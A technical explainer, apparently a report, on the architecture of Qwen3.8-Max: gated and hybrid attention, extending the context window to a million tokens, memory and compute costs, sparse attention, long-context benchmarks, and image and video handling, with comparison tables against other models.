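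Qiu and colleagues give two reasons for the benefit. The first concerns the value and output matrices. In ordinary attention, each head multiplies by one and then the other, with only a weighted sum in between, so the two are mathematically equivalent to a single matrix. That matrix is fairly restricted, because everything has to pass through the short list of numbers in a head. A gate between the two matrices prevents them from combining this way, which explains why a gate after the output matrix hardly helped. This reason also fits another of their experiments, in which they replaced the best gate with a simple rescaling step that added almost no parameters and still lowered the perplexity to 5.847.

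The second reason is that the gate can switch a head off. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so even when no token is relevant to a head, its attention has to go somewhere, and it tends to go to the first token. On average, the first token received 46.7% of all attention in the model without gates and 4.8% in the model with the best gate. That gate's average value was 0.116, so for most tokens it blocked most of the heads' output. When the team restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could no longer switch a head off, perplexity rose to 5.900 and the first token's share returned to 45.1%.

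The gate also seems to help with texts longer than those in training. The team trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one with the gate and one without, on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then extended their position encoding to 128,000 tokens without further training. On RULER, a set of retrieval tasks in long texts, the gated model scored 58.82 at 128,000 tokens and the ungated one 31.65. At 32,000 tokens, before the extension, they scored almost the same. Qiu and colleagues suspect that attention concentrated on the first token adapts badly to the new position encoding, but they say they have no rigorous explanation.

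The gains in Max may be somewhat smaller, for two reasons. First, the benefit may shrink with longer training. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the gate reduced perplexity by about 0.1 after 400 billion tokens but by only 0.05 after 3.5 trillion, though the two runs also used different training settings. Second, the models in these experiments had full attention in every layer, while Max has it in only a quarter of its layers, and its Gated DeltaNet layers have their own output gates.

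### Does the mixture work better than full attention alone?

The Qwen team's most direct evidence is a comparison of three models, each with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. All had 28 layers and were based on the Qwen3.5 architecture. The first used full attention in every layer. The second used full attention in every fourth layer and sliding-window attention, which reaches back only 128 tokens, in the rest. The third used the same layout as Qwen3.8-Max, with Gated DeltaNet replacing the sliding-window attention. The team trained each model on 400 billion tokens in texts of up to about 4,000 tokens, then on another 80 billion in texts of up to about 32,000.

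| Benchmark | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid | Gated DeltaNet hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.65 | 66.30 | 66.26 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 37.59 | 40.67 | 42.82 |
| SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | 21.76 | 22.45 | 23.45 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 49.40 | 45.48 | 53.98 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.13 | 74.22 | 77.07 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.78 | 65.88 | 68.72 |
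| MMMLU (MMLU in other languages) | 47.74 | 51.33 | 54.83 |
| EvalPlus (Python programming) | 51.01 | 52.12 | 49.71 |
| MultiPL-E (several programming languages) | 39.73 | 41.93 | 47.48 |
| **Average** | **49.87** | **51.15** | **53.81** |

Full attention came last, even though it is the only design in which every layer can access the whole text. Most questions in these benchmarks are short, so that ability helps little here. The results suggest that Gated DeltaNet saves computation without lowering quality, and at this scale it seems to help the model learn.

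I would put more weight on the average than on any single row. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid scored 1.3 points below full attention on one programming test and almost 8 points above it on the other. The team reports only one model of each kind, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary between training runs. The team also cautions that the comparison doesn't isolate which component causes each improvement. The comparison comes from a paper about Flash-Next, and the models in it had about a thirtieth of Max's active parameters.

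*Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support. It compares two 7-billion-parameter models trained with the same data recipe, OLMo-3 and OLMo-Hybrid. OLMo-3 uses sliding windows in three of every four layers, and OLMo-Hybrid uses a close variant of Gated DeltaNet. The hybrid did slightly but consistently better.

The exact ratio is less well supported. The Qwen team writes that using full attention in one layer out of four balances efficiency and quality well, and that these layers are particularly important for long texts, but it gives no results for other ratios.

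### Which of these details apply to Max?

Much of the detail above comes from papers and code for related models, but the evidence linking those models to Max is fairly strong. vLLM's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B* gives the downloadable model's software class as Qwen3_5MoeForCausalLM, the text-only mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3.5, with full attention at every fourth layer. MaxText, a library for training language models, describes Qwen3.5's Gated DeltaNet and full-attention layers as identical to those of Qwen3-Next. In vLLM's code for Qwen3-Next, full attention has a sigmoid gate just before the output matrix, the position that worked best in the 2025 experiments.

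Max probably still uses SiLU for the output gate on its Gated DeltaNet layers, but neither its model card nor vLLM's guide specifies the function. Qwen3.5 inherits this gate from Qwen3-Next, and Hugging Face's settings for Qwen3.5's mixture-of-experts models use SiLU as the default activation function. For Flash-Next, the Qwen team replaced SiLU with a sigmoid and reports consistent improvements. A sigmoid gate can only shrink the output it multiplies, whereas a SiLU gate can also enlarge it. For an input of 4, the sigmoid multiplies the output by 0.98 and SiLU multiplies it by 3.93.

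The parameter count assumed that the Gated DeltaNet gate is the same width as the output it controls. This is true in Hugging Face's code for Qwen3.5 models without experts.

Flash-Next has the same three-to-one pattern as Max, but its gate function is not the only difference. Late in pre-training, the Qwen team replaced Flash-Next's full-attention layers with Qwen Sparse Attention, in which a small scoring network ranks blocks of four tokens and the layer reads only about 2,048 tokens from the highest-ranked blocks. Flash-Next also keeps four parallel lists for each token instead of one, and a gate controls what each layer reads from them. In one trial model, one of the four lists carried information from the first layer to much later layers, mostly attention layers. A lookup table with 51 billion parameters also adds information about short sequences of tokens at the second layer. Max reuses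 the Qwen3.5 architecture, so it has none of these changes.

### What each kind of layer contributes

Two 2026 studies of hybrid models found that full attention and Gated DeltaNet have surprising roles. One would expect full attention to be good at exact recall and Gated DeltaNet to be good at giving a general sense of the text, but the studies found a stranger split.

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tests Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with the same three-to-one layout as Max, and Falcon-H1, a hybrid with a different design. The researchers let each model read a passage, then deleted either its KV cache or its fixed-size memories before asking a question.

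When the models could use only the KV cache, they kept 64 to 98% of their normal accuracy at looking up an entry in a small dictionary or an item in a list. They got none right when they could use only the fixed-size memories. They failed even with very short lists, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation.

The result was the opposite for instructions about how to answer. When the passage included an instruction to answer in a certain language, the models followed it 70 to 80% as often as normal with only the fixed-size memories, but about 1% as often with only the KV cache. When the instruction was to answer only in French, a model with only the KV cache could name French as the required language, but it did so in English.

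Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that deleting half of a model's memory could simply disrupt the model, so they also combined the KV cache from one passage with the fixed-size memories from another. Each passage had its own dictionary and required language. In at least 99% of cases, the answer used the dictionary entry from the first passage and the language from the second. Disruption is a much less plausible explanation for this result.

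The fixed-size memories also caused false recognition. After processing a list with "bed", "pillow" and "dream", a model that had only these memories incorrectly identified "sleep" as one of the listed words. It made the same error with "sunlight" after a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight". These errors are consistent with overlapping keys, because the memory retains traces of meaning and word parts but not which parts belonged together.

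If Max works the same way, following an instruction about tone or language depends on memories that decay and get overwritten, while the facts in a document remain in the KV cache. That could matter in a long agent run, where the user gives instructions only at the start. However, the experiments used small models and simple, artificial tasks, so they don't show how long an instruction lasts.

Bandarkar and colleagues studied how hybrids handle different languages by measuring how similar a model's internal lists are for an English sentence and its translation. For 10 of the 13 languages tested, the lists were less similar in the hybrid Qwen3.5-35B-A3B than in the older Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses full attention throughout. Earlier research links low similarity to poorer transfer of skills between languages, but Bandarkar and colleagues don't claim that it does harm here, and the newer model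 is better overall.

Hybrids also did worse at finding facts in non-English texts of moderate length. The clearest case is IBM's Granite 4.0, which comes in a hybrid and a full-attention version trained with the same data recipe. At 8,000 tokens, the hybrid found 52.1% of the facts and the full-attention version 71.2%. At 64,000 tokens, the scores were 34.9% and 38.1%, and in English the hybrid was ahead at that length. Granite has only one full-attention layer in ten, so its results probably overstate the problem for Qwen. Of the two Qwen models, the hybrid found 96.9% at 8,000 tokens and the other 98.2%, and at 64,000 the hybrid was ahead.

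In all the hybrids that Bandarkar and colleagues examined, the similarity between languages changed most abruptly at the first full-attention layer. They then trained hybrids with different layer orders to imitate a full-attention model on multilingual text. Every order that began with full attention beat the conventional order, which begins with several layers that need less computation, and some learned up to 2.5 times as fast. Qwen3.8-Max uses the conventional order, and its fourth layer is the first with full attention. Training a model to imitate a finished one is very different from training it from scratch, so it remains unclear whether a different order would have helped Max.

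Hatamizadeh and colleagues, at NVIDIA, criticise the update rule. In Gated DeltaNet, a single number, β, controls both how much of the old value the layer erases and how much of the new one it writes, so the layer can't, for example, erase the old value completely while writing only half of the new one. The decay gate is equally coarse because it shrinks all 16,384 numbers in a head's memory by the same factor. Kimi Delta Attention, a later variant, gives each of the key's numbers its own decay rate. Gated DeltaNet-2 adds an erase gate with a separate setting for each number in the key, and a write gate with a separate setting for each number in the value.

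In tests with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, Gated DeltaNet-2 had the best overall results among five designs of this type, including the original Gated DeltaNet. Its advantage was clearest when the model had to keep several similar facts apart in a long text, where overlapping keys interfere most. Max uses the older rule, with one decay gate and one write gate per head, but its 23 full-attention layers can partly compensate for that weakness by looking up the original tokens.

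## How does it reach a million tokens of context, and how well does it use them?

The full-attention layers can look up an earlier token only while it is inside the context window. The downloadable model has a native window of 262,144 tokens, which can be extended to 1,010,000. The hosted model offers 1 million by default, though Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* lists a slightly smaller window, 984k, for the September version.

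For agent tasks, Qwen recommends reserving up to 262,144 tokens for reasoning and another 131,072 for the final response. Together, these limits are one and a half times the native window, but in a window of 1,010,000 tokens they leave at least 616,784 for instructions, documents and tool results.

### How the model encodes position

Extending the window is mainly a problem of position encoding. The rotary encoding described in the previous section rotates 64 of the 256 numbers in each query and key. These form 32 pairs, and each pair works like the hand of a clock, turning by a fixed angle with every token. The angle per token, in radians, is

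$$\theta_i = b^{-i/32}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, 31$$

where *b* is a constant called the base. When a layer compares a query at position *m* with a key at position *n*, only the difference between the two rotations affects the score:

$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)\cdot(R_{n\theta}\,k) = q\cdot R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k$$

Here *R* rotates a pair by the angle in its subscript. Positions 10 and 7 therefore give the same result as positions 1,010 and 1,007.

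The model card doesn't give the base, so the following table uses 10 million for illustration.

| Pair | Tokens per full turn | Rotation over 262,144 tokens | Rotation over 1,010,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *i* = 0 | 6.3 | about 42,000 turns | about 161,000 turns |
| *i* = 16 | 19,900 | 13 turns | 51 turns |
| *i* = 24 | 1.1 million | 84° | 325° |
| *i* = 31 | 38 million | 2.5° | 9.6° |

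The fast pairs go through every angle many times within the native window, so a longer text adds no new angles for them. But it can turn the slow pairs to angles that didn't occur in training. If training stopped at 262,144 tokens, pair 24 never turned by more than 84°, so the model wasn't trained on that pair at 200° or 300°.

### Three ways to extend the window

The simplest way is to raise the limit, leave the rotations as they are and hope that the model copes with unfamiliar angles.

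Position interpolation instead divides every position by the extension factor, here about 3.85, so that the last token of a million-token text gets the same angles as the last token of the native window. This keeps all the angles within the range used in training, but makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. The fastest-rotating pair of dimensions would turn by only 15° from one token to the next, rather than the usual 57°.

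A method called YaRN avoids most of this loss. It leaves the fast pairs unchanged, slows the slow pairs by the full factor, and slows those in between by less. It also sharpens the attention weights a little, because a longer text spreads them over more tokens.

Qwen's model card doesn't name a method for Max. The only documented procedure seems to be in vLLM's guide, which raises both the longest text the server accepts and the highest position in the model's configuration to 1,010,000. The guide gives no scaling factor. Unless the published configuration already contains one, this is the simplest of the three methods.

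That may work better in Max than in an ordinary model, because three quarters of the numbers in each attention head don't rotate, and the Gated DeltaNet layers read tokens in order without any position encoding. Nobody has published a test of this. Alibaba also hasn't disclosed how it extends the hosted model's window, and it may use a different method.

The Qwen team has used YaRN before, with Qwen3-VL, an earlier model for images and video. Willison (2025) quotes the team's description of a test in which the model had to find a single frame inserted into a long video. It found the frame every time in videos of up to 256,000 tokens, and 99.5% of the time when YaRN extended the window to a million tokens.

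### How much memory a long text needs

Each full-attention layer stores a key and a value for every token, with four heads of 256 numbers each. For 23 layers, this makes

$$23 \times 2 \times 4 \times 256 = 47{,}104 \text{ values per token}$$

or about 94 kB in 16-bit numbers. The memories of the Gated DeltaNet layers hold 69 × 128 × 16,384, or about 145 million, values at any length. That is as much as the KV cache of a 3,072-token text, so in longer texts the KV cache is the larger of the two.

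| Length of text | KV cache, 23 layers | KV cache if all 92 layers used full attention | Gated DeltaNet memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,072 tokens | 0.3 GB | 1.2 GB | 0.3 GB |
| 262,144 tokens | 25 GB | 99 GB | 0.3 GB |
| 1,010,000 tokens | 95 GB | 381 GB | 0.3 GB |

The figures are for one text, and a server needs a separate cache for each user. At full length, the cache would take up about a third of the memory of an NVIDIA B300, one of the largest AI chips. Sharing keys and values between query heads saves even more memory than the hybrid layout does. If all 92 layers used full attention and each of the 64 query heads had its own keys and values, one text of 1,010,000 tokens would need a 6.1 TB cache, larger than the model's weights.

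Servers can halve the size of the KV cache by storing it in 8-bit numbers, as vLLM's sample commands do. Figures in the guide also allow a rough check on this arithmetic. In one setup, 70 GiB of cache had room for 25 requests of 262,144 tokens or 506 requests of 9,240 tokens. If each of eight chips has 70 GiB of cache and stores one of the four key-value heads, the long requests would need about 73 GiB per chip and the short ones about 68 GiB.

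The long requests have 28 times as many tokens as the short ones, but the server could hold only 20 times as many short requests as long ones, because every request needs its own fixed-size Gated DeltaNet memory.

### How much computation it needs

For each earlier token, a query head multiplies and adds 256 pairs of numbers to calculate the score, and then does the same amount of work to blend in the value. Counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation, this gives

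$$23 \times 64 \times 256 \times 4 \approx 1.5 \text{ million operations per token of context}$$

Applying the weights takes about 190 billion operations per token at any context length. Attention takes the same number at about 126,000 tokens of context, about twice as many at the end of the native window, and about eight times as many at a million tokens. With full attention in all 92 layers, it would match the weights at about 31,500 tokens and take 32 times as many operations at a million. The Gated DeltaNet updates add only about a billion operations per token, regardless of context length.

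Early tokens have little text before them, so the average token takes less computation than the last one. Even so, processing one text of 1,010,000 tokens takes about 2.5 times as many operations as processing four separate texts of a quarter that length. Splitting a job into independent parts therefore saves a lot of computation, but the model can't make connections between the parts.

When the model generates text, moving data often limits speed more than arithmetic does. For each new token, the full-attention layers read the whole KV cache, which is 95 GB at full context length in 16-bit numbers. A server can read the weights once for many users at the same time, but it must read each user's cache separately.

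Long inputs are common with agents because the harness usually resends the whole history to the model at every step. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8* reports that on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, Qwen3.8-Max took 64 steps per task, compared with 14 for Qwen3.7-Max, and its input grew 15-fold.

A server can avoid most of the repeated computation by caching its results from one step to the next. In tests with 128,000-token documents, APIYI (2026), a company that resells access to the hosted model, found that up to 98.6% of the input came from the cache. However, the same opening text was not always cached.

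### Qwen Sparse Attention

In its 23 full-attention layers, Max still compares each token with the whole text. Flash-Next avoids most of this work with Qwen Sparse Attention, which uses a small scoring network called the indexer.

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* explains the procedure. The indexer has its own short keys, of 128 numbers each. It averages the keys of every four consecutive tokens into one and only then encodes the position, since averaging keys with different rotations would blur them. It then scores each block *b* for the current token *i* with four query heads:

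$$I_{ib} = \sum_{h=1}^{4} \text{ReLU}\!\left(q_i^h \cdot \bar k_b\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer applies ordinary attention to the 2,048 tokens in the 512 highest-scoring blocks, plus any tokens at the end that don't yet fill a block. In a million-token text, that is about 0.2% of the tokens.

The team introduced sparse attention in two stages, using texts of 256,000 tokens. For the first 2 billion tokens, it trained only the indexer, to predict which tokens full attention would focus on. It then trained the whole model with sparse attention for another 200 billion tokens. The second stage was necessary because, in trials with a smaller model, switching to sparse attention straight after the first stage clearly reduced scores, and training the indexer and the rest of the model together restored them. Users of the downloadable Max model would need a large training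 run to add sparse attention, since that model was never trained with it.

After this training, Flash-Next's prediction loss differed from a full-attention version's by only about 0.0001. At a context of a million tokens, sparse attention processed input 7.6 times as fast as full attention and generated output 4.9 times as fast. These speedups include the indexer but cover only the attention calculation. If attention took up eight ninths of the processing time, as the operation counts suggest for Max at that length, making it 7.6 times as fast would let the whole model process input about 4.4 times as fast.

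The theoretical savings are much larger. With Flash-Next's indexer settings, Max would need about 9 billion operations for attention at 1,010,000 tokens, about 170 times fewer than the 1.5 trillion it needs now. SemiAnalysis, which benchmarks AI hardware and software, cautions that such savings are a poor guide to actual speed, which depends on tasks such as building the index and reading scattered pieces of memory.

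The work of reading the selected tokens stops growing once the 2,048-token limit takes effect, but the indexer still has to score every block. SemiAnalysis also describes the work of attention as a whole as levelling off at that limit, which is true only of the reading. With Max's dimensions, scoring would take more work than reading once the context exceeds about 524,000 tokens. Sparse attention also doesn't shrink the KV cache, because a later token may attend to blocks that the current one skipped.

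### How well the model uses long texts

The model card gives two results for long texts:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.7-Max | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MRCR v2, 256K tokens, eight needles | 92.9 | 86.7 | 83.2 | 93.8 |
| LongBench v2 | 66.3 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 67.1 |

MRCR hides several nearly identical requests, called "needles", in a long conversation. There might be eight requests for a poem on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce the third poem, so finding a passage on the right topic isn't enough. Max's score of 92.9 is strong evidence that it can retrieve exact text across its native window.

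LongBench v2 tests understanding more than retrieval. According to LLM Stats' *LongBench v2*, it has 503 multiple-choice questions about documents, conversations, code and data, with texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. Human experts given 15 minutes per question scored 53.7%, according to the benchmark's own site, *LongBench v2*. Qwen3.8-Max answered about five more questions correctly than Qwen3.7-Max, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It scored only about three points higher than the largest Qwen3.5 model, which LLM Stats lists at 63.2, despite being six times as large.

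Artificial Analysis found no improvement in its independent testing. Its long-context test has 100 questions, each on a set of documents such as company reports or legal papers. The sets average about 100,000 tokens, and answers must combine information from several places (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Qwen3.8-Max scored two points lower than Qwen3.7-Max, according to The Decoder. With so few questions, this is weak evidence of a decline, but it suggests the large gain on MRCR hasn't carried over to reasoning about documents. Artificial Analysis has since revised the test, and Kimi K3 ranks first on the new version with 88.7% (*AA-LCR v1.1*).

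APIYI ran a much easier test of the hosted model on launch day. It hid unique markers in the middle and at the end of texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and the model found all of them. The longest requests took about 80 seconds each.

Of these tests, only LongBench v2 goes beyond the native window, and Qwen reports its overall score without a breakdown by length. Qwen also doesn't explain how it handled texts longer than a million tokens. Nobody seems to have published separate results for Qwen3.8-Max on texts between 262,144 and a million tokens. The coding benchmarks for which the model card states a window used 256K, so they don't test the extended window either.

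The closest available evidence is for Flash-Next, which the Qwen team tested on RULER at up to a million tokens, with both full and sparse attention. RULER is a set of retrieval tasks that the team also used to test attention gates.

| Test and length | Full attention | Sparse attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RULER, 128K–256K | 99.81 | 99.62 |
| RULER, 256K–512K | 97.65 | 98.95 |
| RULER, 512K–1M | 90.08 | 93.00 |
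| MRCR, 256K | 94.20 | 93.00 |
| MRCR, 512K | 30.66 | 40.53 |
| MRCR, 1M | 20.71 | 26.44 |

Scores fell only slightly on RULER. On the eight-needle MRCR test, the full-attention version lost two thirds of its score between 256K and 512K tokens, just beyond the length of its training texts. The sparse-attention version did somewhat better, perhaps because it attends to fewer irrelevant tokens, but its scores also fell sharply.

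At 256K, Flash-Next with full attention scored about as well as Max on its version of MRCR, so Max's 92.9 doesn't rule out a similar collapse. But Max is far larger, and its post-training may have included longer texts, so it could do much better. Until someone tests it, users who need exact details from a very long text have good reason to keep the relevant parts within 262,144 tokens.

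## How does it handle images and video?

The hosted model turns images and video into tokens, so they share the context window with text. Alibaba has not published the part of Qwen3.8-Max that does this, and the downloadable model lacks it. The account below is therefore mostly inferred from related models. The closest is Qwen3.8-27B, whose published files do include vision. Qwen's model card describes it as a language model with a vision encoder, a separate and much smaller network that converts pictures into lists of numbers.

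### From pixels to tokens

A language model looks up each text token in its embedding table to get a list of numbers. The vision encoder calculates the same kind of list for each patch, or small square, of an image. The language model then processes the image and text lists together, as *Counting Circuits* (2026) explains for an older model, LLaVA-1.5. In Max, each list would need 8,192 numbers, and the routers would choose experts for an image patch just as they do for a text token.

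The vision encoder probably accounts for a tiny share of Max's 2.4 trillion parameters. The encoder in Qwen3-VL, the team's 2025 vision model, has about 543 million parameters, according to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025). An encoder of that size would add about 0.02% to Max's total.

Alibaba Cloud's *Image and video understanding* gives a formula for the number of tokens in an image, which covers the Qwen3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models:

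$$\text{image tokens} = \frac{h \times w}{32 \times 32} + 2$$

Here *h* and *w* are the height and width in pixels, rounded to multiples of 32, and the two extra tokens mark the start and end of the image. A 1,920 × 1,080 pixel screenshot has 60 × 34 squares after rounding and takes 2,042 tokens. Doubling both its height and width would roughly quadruple the token count.

For video, the software samples frames and the model handles them in pairs, so that one token covers the same square in two successive frames:

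$$\text{video tokens} = \left\lceil \frac{n}{2} \right\rceil \times \frac{h}{32} \times \frac{w}{32} + 2$$

where *n* is the number of frames. The default is two frames per second, and users can choose anything from one frame every ten seconds to ten per second, according to a Chinese guide from Alibaba Cloud that uses Qwen3.8-Max in its examples. At the default rate, a minute of video at 640 × 352 pixels becomes about 13,200 tokens.

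The formulas very likely apply to Qwen3.8 too. The Qwen3.8-27B card equates a limit of 469,762,048 pixels with "224k video tokens". If "k" means 1,024, each token covers exactly 2,048 pixels, or two 32 × 32-pixel squares.

The model also needs the position of each square. A word has one position in a text, but a square in a video has a vertical position, a horizontal position and a time. Qwen3.8-27B divides the 32 rotating pairs of its position encoding among these three dimensions, in groups of 11, 11 and 10. It interleaves the groups so that every dimension gets both fast and slow pairs. For text, all three positions are the same number, so the encoding works exactly like the one-dimensional kind. Max also has 32 rotating pairs, so it could use the same scheme without changing how it processes text.

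The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also describes giving the language model information from several levels of the encoder and writing the time of each video frame as text. The card for Qwen3.8-27B mentions neither feature, so it is unclear whether Max has them.

### Training on text and images together

In late fusion, developers finish training a language model on text, attach a separately trained vision encoder, and then train the combination on images. In early fusion, they mix images into the training data from the beginning. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) lists Qwen3-VL as an example of late fusion. Qwen3.5 uses early fusion, and Qwen reports that training the model on trillions of mixed tokens was nearly as efficient as training on text alone.

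*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes Max as trained the same way, with early fusion. Alibaba says only that the model's vision is native and its architecture is based on Qwen3.5, which makes early fusion likely but doesn't confirm it.

The main argument for early fusion is that a finished language model has already fixed how it represents things, so visual information added later has to fit a system built for text. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* makes this argument and reports that visual learning is stronger when images are mixed in early.

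In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) found more of a trade-off. They trained models with 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters on a fixed amount of data and varied when the images came in. Late fusion made the models better at predicting image captions but worse at predicting text. Text prediction worsened by about the same amount at every model size, while the improvement on captions halved with each fourfold increase in model size. The improvement on captions also didn't lead to higher scores on visual benchmarks.

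These results favour early fusion for a very large model, though Max has nearly 700 times as many parameters as the largest model Liew and colleagues trained. The team also found that more text is a poor substitute for pictures, since a text token helped a model learn to predict captions only about 1% as much as a caption token did.

*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that early fusion beat late fusion in every comparison, though the margin shrank as training compute grew. The paper uses "late fusion" for any model with a separate vision encoder, regardless of when images are introduced in training. Qwen3.8-27B has such an encoder, so this result is weaker evidence about Qwen's design.

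Qwen reports that Qwen3.5 matched Qwen3 and outperformed Qwen3-VL in reasoning, coding, agent tasks and visual understanding. But the team also changed the architecture and training data between those generations, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from early fusion.

If Alibaba did train Max this way, images helped shape the downloadable weights too, even though those weights can't process images. Users couldn't simply attach the encoder from Qwen3.8-27B, because it produces lists of 5,120 numbers for its own language model, and Max needs lists of 8,192. They would at least have to train a connecting layer.

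### Vision as feedback

Qwen3.8-Max uses vision to check the results of code it writes. The harness runs the code and returns a screenshot or rendered image. The model compares the image with the request, changes the code and checks again. In its launch post, in Tabbit's translation, the Qwen team explains the need for this with the example of a program that runs without errors but draws a television upside down. Without vision, the model would have to work out the television's orientation from the coordinates alone.

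According to the post, uses for this loop include rebuilding a website from a screenshot and turning a floor plan into a 3D interior in Blender, a modelling program. The team also used rendered output to calculate rewards in reinforcement learning, so the model was presumably trained to produce work that looks right.

A hundred full-HD screenshots take up about 204,000 tokens, more than three quarters of the model's native context window, unless the harness removes old ones.

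Max scored 69.9 on QwenBlenderBench, an in-house test, compared with 41.5 for Qwen3.7-Plus, an earlier Qwen model with vision. On Vision2Web, which tests building websites from visual designs, Max scored 69.0 and Qwen3.7-Plus scored 42.1. These are large gains, but better coding could explain much of them. Running the same model on the same tasks with and without the screenshots would be the most useful experiment, but Alibaba hasn't published one.

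### RecreationBench

The Qwen team built RecreationBench to test coding and visual feedback together. The model gets a running application and has to write its own version from scratch, without seeing the source code or accessing the network. It can only operate the application with clicks and keyboard input, according to The Decoder. The tests cover Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web.

To recreate a calculator, for example, the model would have to try the buttons and find out what happens after a division by zero, because a screenshot would show only the layout. It would then have to write the code and compare its version with the original.

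| Model | RecreationBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 47.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2 |

Max came second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3.8-27B's score is more surprising, because the model is almost 90 times smaller than Max and still nearly matched GPT-5.6 Sol. It may be very good at this kind of task, or Qwen's training may have suited Qwen's own benchmark particularly well. Outsiders can't easily check, since the launch post doesn't explain how the team scored the copies or how many applications it used.

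An earlier demonstration of Qwen3.7-Plus involved a similar task. According to The Decoder, that model operated the macOS Stocks app, wrote its own version, connected it to live prices and ran ten tests on it. RecreationBench is stricter, at least in cutting off network access.

### Can it handle 100 hours of video?

The context window alone can't explain Alibaba's claim that the model can make a 100-hour livestream searchable. A million tokens spread over 100 hours is only 2.8 tokens per second of video. At the default two frames per second, the model needs at least four tokens per second, even if it shrinks each frame to about 64 × 64 pixels.

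If a user instead sampled one frame every ten seconds, the whole video would barely fit at about 320 × 180 pixels per frame, with no room for a question or an answer. The hosted model also accepts at most two hours per video file and 64 files per request, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Text Generation and Visual Understanding*, so the user would first have to cut the recording into at least 50 pieces.

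The launch post describes a different method: the system organises people, events, times and scenes into a "Graph memory" outside the context window. The software for this is part of Qwen-MM-Plugins, a set of extensions for agent harnesses that Alibaba released with the model. One extension, video-memory, builds a hierarchical memory of a long video, and the agent answers questions from that memory instead of watching the video again (Qwen, 2026). For example, the agent would search the memory to find when a presenter first showed a kettle. If the kettle wasn't in the memory, the agent would have to go back to the footage.

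The Qwen team tested several models with and without a memory system built on these plugins. LVBench and EgoLife both test long-video understanding.

| Model | LVBench, no memory | LVBench, with memory | EgoLife, with memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 81.8 | 85.6 | 80.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | not reported | 90.1 | 82.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.3 | 84.3 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.8 | 84.2 | 70.8 |
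| Qwen3.7-Plus | 76.2 | 74.5 | 68.8 |

Without the memory, Max had the best reported score on LVBench. Adding the memory raised Max's score by 3.8 points and Claude Opus 4.8's by 17, so Claude nearly caught up. Much of the ability to handle very long videos therefore seems to come from the external system, which other models can also use, although Qwen3.7-Plus did slightly worse with it. The post gives no score for a 100-hour video, so the only support for the headline claim is Alibaba's description.

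Sound is another limitation. Alibaba lists text, images and video as inputs for Max, but not audio, and the token formula counts only frames. In a livestream, much of the information may be in what people say. In September, Alibaba added a separate plugin called omni-memory that records speech and other sounds, but it uses a different family of Qwen models.

The plugins work outside the model, so they can also help models without vision. Morishige (2026), in *I tried attaching eyes and ears to DeepSeek V4 Flash*, combined them with a small multimodal model to give a text-only model access to images and sound. Someone running the downloadable Max model could try the same, but Max would then depend on another model's descriptions and miss whatever they left out.

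### Results on other visual tasks

The following scores also come from the translated launch post. The translation seems accurate, because Qwen's own card for Qwen3.8-27B lists Qwen3.7-Plus scores on 12 of the same benchmarks, and all 12 match. However, the Qwen team ran most of the tests itself.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.7-Plus | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
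| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 86.1 | 73.3 | 83.4 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0, tasks fully completed | 19.4 | 2.8 | 20.6 | – | – |
| OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit | 46.7 | 21.5 | 54.8 | 66.1 | 62.6 |
| WebArena-Verified (using websites) | 66.8 | 55.3 | 67.9 | 71.3 | 69.7 |
| AndroidWorld (using a phone) | 85.3 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 88.8 | 77.6 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 82.3 | 79.0 | 75.6 | 81.2 | 83.0 |
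| BabyVision (visual reasoning), no code | 82.0 | 64.7 | 28.4 | 42.5 | 65.5 |
| BabyVision, with code | 91.3 | 70.4 | 81.2 | 90.5 | 88.9 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 (reading documents) | 92.1 | 91.4 | 86.5 | 89.5 | 86.7 |
| VideoMME v2, with subtitles | 68.3 | 59.7 | 49.0 | 52.2 | 71.1 |

Max leads on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, but completes fewer than one task in five on the newer OSWorld 2.0. It also trails Claude Opus 4.8 on that test, both on tasks completed and on partial credit, and its partial-credit score is almost 20 points behind Fable 5's. I would give OSWorld 2.0 more weight, because OSWorld-Verified no longer separates strong models well. Even Qwen3.8-27B scores 84.3 on it, less than two points below Max.

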